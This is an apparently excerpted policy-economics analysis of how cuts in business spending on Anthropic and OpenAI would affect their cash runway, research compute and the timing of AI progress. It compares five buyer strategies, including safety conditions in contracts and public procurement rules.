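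Anthropic's recent growth provides a crude check on these cases. If 60% to 73% of the compute it added with each new dollar of revenue in the second and third quarters went to research, the pass-through was between 19 and 58 cents, which fits the first two cases. Anthropic had ordered most of that compute long before, so the match may be partly luck. The third case also leaves out loans such as those that financed Anthropic's leased chips and data centres.

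### How long Anthropic's cash would last

In the short run, signed contracts set Anthropic's compute bill. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that, according to the filing of 10 November, Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. That averages $17.7 billion a quarter in the first year and $29.3 billion a quarter from then until the end of 2030, compared with a third-quarter bill of $9.9 billion.

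The table assumes that revenue drops once from its third-quarter level of $17.0 billion and stays at the lower level. It also assumes that compute costs consist only of the committed payments and that other cash costs stay at $4.6 billion a quarter. Anthropic's cash is either the $131.9 billion it held in September or about $237 billion, which includes the proceeds of the flotation and the $26 billion of shares that suppliers bought alongside it.

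| Fall in revenue | Quarterly revenue, $ billion | Quarters that $132 billion lasts | Quarters that $237 billion lasts | Compute left for R&D per quarter in the first year, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0 | 11 | 17 | 14.3 |
| 10% | 15.3 | 10 | 15 | 14.6 |
| 30% | 11.9 | 8 | 13 | 15.3 |
| 50% | 8.5 | 7 | 11 | 16.0 |

Anthropic could pay its bills with the money it now has for nearly three years if business customers halved their spending, and for about four years if its revenue merely stopped growing. Its spending commitments assume growth, so a stall alone would cause most of the shortfall. Halving sales would make the cash run out only four to six quarters sooner.

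Dario Amodei has said that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, so that it can meet its obligations if demand disappoints. The table suggests that even this scenario must include substantial growth, unless Anthropic expects to keep raising money.

Several things could make Anthropic's cash last longer. About a quarter of the commitments are conditional, and Anthropic gave its underwriters an option to buy up to 15% more shares than it first offered. Its operations also generated $6.6 billion of cash in nine months, according to Sacra, compared with about $4.1 billion of adjusted operating profit. But EconoTimes reports another $150 billion to $175 billion of expected compute payments outside the stated total.

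### How long OpenAI's cash would last

OpenAI has nearly as much cash as Anthropic had before its IPO, but it is spending far more than it earns. According to the *Financial Times*, as relayed by Dina, OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was larger than Anthropic's since it was founded. OpenAI plans to spend about $145 billion in 2027, with revenue of $105 billion.

The next table extends the earlier estimate of what OpenAI would burn in 2027 if its sales stayed flat. As before, the low figure is what it would burn if it avoided the cost of serving its missing customers, and the high figure is what it would burn if it cut nothing.

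| Fall in revenue | Revenue in 2027, $ billion | Cash burn in 2027, $ billion | Quarters the cash lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 63–95 | 4–8 |
| 10% | 45 | 66–100 | 4–8 |
| 30% | 35 | 70–110 | 4–7 |
| 50% | 25 | 74–120 | 3–7 |

OpenAI would have to change its plans within one or two years in every row, including the first, which reflects its actual sales trend in October and November. It also has fewer ways to fill the gap, because it is struggling to raise its funding round and has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive.

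### Why research could speed up at first

Customers who bought less from Anthropic to slow its training would instead leave it with more compute for research in the first year, as the last column of its table shows. Anthropic pays for the same chips that year whatever its customers do. Each dollar of lost sales frees about 20 cents' worth of compute that had been serving customers, and researchers can use it. If revenue halved, Anthropic would have 12% more compute for research than if revenue held steady, and more than twice what it used in the third quarter.

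OpenAI's serving costs were higher, at 57 cents per dollar of revenue in 2025, so losing a customer might free more chips there. But OpenAI would also have to start saving money sooner.

Anthropic might let some short-term rentals lapse instead of using all the freed capacity. Chips used to serve customers also suit research agents better than large training runs, because research agents work much like customers' agents.

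| Time after the cut | What limits the lab | Change in R&D compute per dollar of lost sales |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | Contracts fix the number of chips | Zero to +20 cents |
| One year | Contracts still hold; OpenAI may have begun to save | Slightly positive at Anthropic, probably negative at OpenAI |
| Three years or more | New contracts depend on sales and investors | −24 cents to −$1.02 |

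If customers boycotted Anthropic for a year and then came back, Anthropic would have extra compute for research during that year and would spend only part of its cash. The boycott would slow later training only if it led Anthropic or its investors to order less capacity for 2028 and after. A permanent 10% cut in business demand might therefore slow training more than a one-year cut of 50%.

### From less compute to later dates

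If businesses permanently cut their spending on Anthropic and OpenAI by 30%, the two labs would lose about $26 billion a year, based on autumn spending of about $62 billion a year at Anthropic and $25 billion at OpenAI. The labs were spending roughly $56 billion a year on R&D compute, assuming that OpenAI devotes 60% of its compute to research.

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's compute grows fourfold a year. At that rate, a lab with 22% less compute than planned reaches each level of compute about two months late.

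| Case | R&D compute lost, $ billion a year | Share of the two labs' total | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs protect research | 6 | 11% | 1 month |
| Labs cut in proportion | 13 | 22% | 2 months |
| Same, and they raise less capital | 27 | 48% | 5 to 6 months |

These delays would appear only after the contracts adjusted. The estimates hold if sales and research budgets grow at the same rate, and they overstate the loss at OpenAI, whose margin is lower than Anthropic's.

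A cut that slowed compute growth would cause longer delays than a one-off loss of compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) modelled this in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, using the time horizon measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is the length of the software tasks that AI agents complete with 50% reliability, and it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

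In their model, the time horizon *Y* depends on training compute *C* multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms *A*. Algorithms improve faster when a lab spends more compute on experiments, *E*, and may improve more slowly as ideas become harder to find:

> Y = F(A × C)
> rate of improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

If experiments and training each take a constant share of R&D compute, the growth rate of *A* settles at λ/β times the growth rate of compute. The time horizon has also grown at a steady rate while compute did. It follows that the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve that of the time horizon.

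| Growth of R&D compute | Time for the horizon to double | Time for a 32-fold longer horizon | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold a year | 7 months | 35 months | none |
| Threefold a year | 8.8 months | 44 months | 9 months |
| Twofold a year | 14 months | 70 months | 35 months |

A lab whose compute grows threefold a year instead of fourfold has 44% less after two years, close to the worst-case loss from a 30% cut in business demand. Businesses would have to keep cutting further to hold growth down for longer than two years.

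Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share algorithms but differ in size. The time horizon rose with training compute roughly as predicted, and a single slope explained about 91% of the variation. The gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models, and the researchers do not consider the test decisive. They also applied the model to OpenAI's 2025 spending plans, in which growth slowed from about 2028, and projected that this would delay one-month tasks at 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033. OpenAI has since raised its spending plans, so these dates are outdated, but the proportional rule does not depend on them.

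Labs could also hide a slowdown for a while by giving training a larger share of their total compute. According to Epoch AI's analysis of lead times, this could keep the compute in their training runs growing fivefold a year for one or two more years. Total compute would keep growing even if spending stopped growing, because a company that buys the same value of chips every year keeps adding to its stock, and the chips improve.

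The main limit on these delays is that Alphabet and Meta barely depend on business buyers. The leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so if Anthropic and OpenAI fell six months behind schedule, Google could take the lead with little or no delay at the frontier. Once a cut had delayed Anthropic and OpenAI by a few months, a deeper one would mostly change which lab is ahead.

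### If AI does more of the research

Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute, not labour, limits research. Their model therefore rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve algorithms so quickly that progress no longer needs more chips. In an appendix they add a labour term, *L*, with weight α:

> growth of A = (λ/β) × [(1 − α) × growth of E + α × growth of L]

If research labour grows as fast as compute, the earlier result holds. If AI agents make research labour grow much faster, compute matters less. For example, with invented values of α = 0.5 and λ/β = 1, and research labour growing tenfold a year, cutting compute growth from fourfold to twofold a year (half the rate in logarithms) would slow progress by about a third instead of a half.

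Anthropic warned in its 2 November filing that it might soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", Rijo reported. It said in its 10 November amendment that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

Research agents need chips to run on, so research labour still depends on compute. But this also makes the short-run reversal more likely, because a lab with idle serving chips could run more research agents within days, without waiting for the next large training run. A loss of customers in 2027 might then speed up research just as AI is beginning to do more of it.

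### Five ways to use the spending

Buyers could do more than cut their spending. The table compares five designs, using Anthropic's customer figures for the twelve months to September 2026 and assuming its top five customers brought in a quarter of its revenue.

| Design | Buyers needed | Who gains | What leaks abroad | What buyers give up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General cut | For a 10% fall, two of the top five or about 2,400 other large customers | Remaining customers, Alphabet, Meta | Spare chips that foreign firms can rent | Work worth more than the tokens cost |
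| Cheaper or older models | The same spending, spread over more buyers | Companies that host open-weight models | Users, and a little revenue, for Chinese labs | Capability, mainly in coding |
| A lab judged safer | Enough to shift a few points of market share | The chosen lab | Very little | Very little |
| Safety conditions in contracts | Possibly the top five alone | Labs that already comply | Sales to buyers who set no conditions | Discounts or other terms |
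| Public procurement rules | One large government | Labs with staff to handle compliance | Sales to other governments | Sometimes the best model |

**A general cut** needs the most participants and achieves the least. If the five largest customers didn't take part, about 7,300 other large customers would have to leave Anthropic completely to lower its revenue by 30%. *State of AI* points out that code which saves a developer an hour is worth far more than the few dollars of tokens used to produce it. A company that withholds $10 of spending might lose $50 or more of work, while the lab loses $8 of margin. The company would also lose ground to competitors that kept buying.

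Zhang and colleagues calculate that the race leads labs to invest less than would be best for buyers and developers together, because customers receive benefits that developers cannot charge for. The calculation holds the labs' strategies fixed, and it does not settle whether the race is worth its risks to everybody else.

Switching to cheaper or older models would cost buyers much less and may save them money, so more of them would take part. If open-weight models cost a sixth as much, a company that moves $100 of Claude usage to a DeepSeek model spends about $17, mostly with whoever runs the model. If DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, receives 8% of that, it gains a little over $1, while Anthropic loses $80 of margin. The extra users may also help DeepSeek raise money.

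Switching models takes work, because companies build integrations, prompts and tests around a particular one. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) argues that a large enough price difference can still persuade companies to switch, citing the startup Lindy, which reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek. Businesses that use models mainly for coding are the least likely to switch for a lower price.

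Anthropic loses no revenue when customers stay on an older Claude model at the same price, but its reward for releasing a new one shrinks, and that reward is part of what drives the race between labs. The effect would be brief, because developers announce a model's retirement after a median of eleven months and stop serving it after sixteen.

**Moving to a lab judged safer** has the strongest argument in its favor but also faces the most serious objections. A customer who switches takes a sale from one lab and gives it to a rival, so a small number of buyers can change the labs' relative positions. If buyers chose on safety, a lab would lose fewer sales by being cautious. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader can also be more careful when its lead is longer, so customers who widen a careful lab's lead would make the race safer.

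However, the favoured lab gets more money for research. Anthropic keeps about 80 cents of each dollar after serving customers, while OpenAI kept 43 cents in 2025. Moving $100 of customer spending from OpenAI to Anthropic would leave the two labs with about $37 more between them, so total spending on frontier research could rise. Anthropic has said it will not slow down alone, so it might use a longer lead to go faster. The lab that lost the customers might take more risks to win them back, or look for buyers who care less.

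Buyers would also have to decide which lab is safer, which is hard to judge from outside. If they went by general reputation, they would mostly be rewarding public relations. The design works better if buyers reward a specific act that outsiders can check, such as giving independent evaluators the same access as employees, and move their money back if the lab stops doing it.

**Safety conditions in contracts** let buyers keep using the product while bargaining over how the lab behaves. A clause could require the lab to report serious incidents within days, arrange outside testing before a release, or delay the release if the model fails a test. The lab will accept only if it would lose more by refusing than by complying.

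Zhang and colleagues found that a frontier model loses about 7% of its revenue share each week as rivals release new ones, which gives a rough estimate of what complying would cost a lab. A lab that held back its next model for six weeks would lose about a third of its share by the end, and an average of 18% over the period. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, that loss would be about $1.4 billion. Its top five customers paid it about $3.6 billion that quarter, so together they could threaten to withhold more than the delay would cost. The $1.4 billion is probably too high, because large companies switch models more slowly than the developers on OpenRouter.

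These customers also want the next model, so they would be asking for a delay that hurts them and benefits people who are not paying. Competition law may also restrict companies from jointly boycotting a supplier. Buyers can get conditions that serve them directly, such as reports of agents exceeding their authority, much more easily than conditions on training.

A customer that negotiates for better incident reports could also help the lab finance its next data centre. A customer who pays as it goes has little to offer in return for such a clause, so it would probably have to promise a minimum spend for several years, and lenders and investors value that kind of promise.

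**Public procurement rules** have the same limits as private contracts, and the government has more influence than its spending suggests. The Pentagon's agreement, for example, was a tiny part of Anthropic's revenue. A rule would matter mainly if contractors, states and large companies adopted the same standard, and a lab might then find it simplest to meet it for all its customers.

The Pentagon dispute suggests that a rule covering what the government buys is easier to defend legally than one that punishes a lab's other business. But in that dispute, the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions on the model. Procurement rules give labs the incentives the current administration prefers, and those can change at the next election.

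Narrow conditions that outsiders can check seem the most useful of the five, whether a company or a government sets them. They need only a few buyers and cost those buyers little, but they would improve testing and reporting more than they would slow training.

### Chips, loans and laws

Chip restrictions avoid the offset almost entirely, because a lab can't train on hardware it doesn't have, whatever its customers do. The November rule on renting chips abroad could at least double the time between Moonshot's major models, while a permanent 30% cut in demand from Western businesses would delay Anthropic and OpenAI by one to six months. However, the rule applies only to some countries, and smuggling weakens it.

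Labs have far fewer lenders than customers. The lenders behind Anthropic's first chip loan release the money in stages, so they could in principle check a safety condition at each one. They could also withhold money before a chip arrives, whereas customers can act only after Anthropic has signed for it. However, lenders want to be repaid, and a lab that slows down may earn less money to repay them.

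A law takes longer and is easier for a company to lobby against, but it can affect Alphabet and Meta, which business buyers can barely influence. Customers' main advantage over all three alternatives is that they can act immediately, without anyone's permission. In the first year, a cut in their spending would mostly free up some chips for the labs' researchers.
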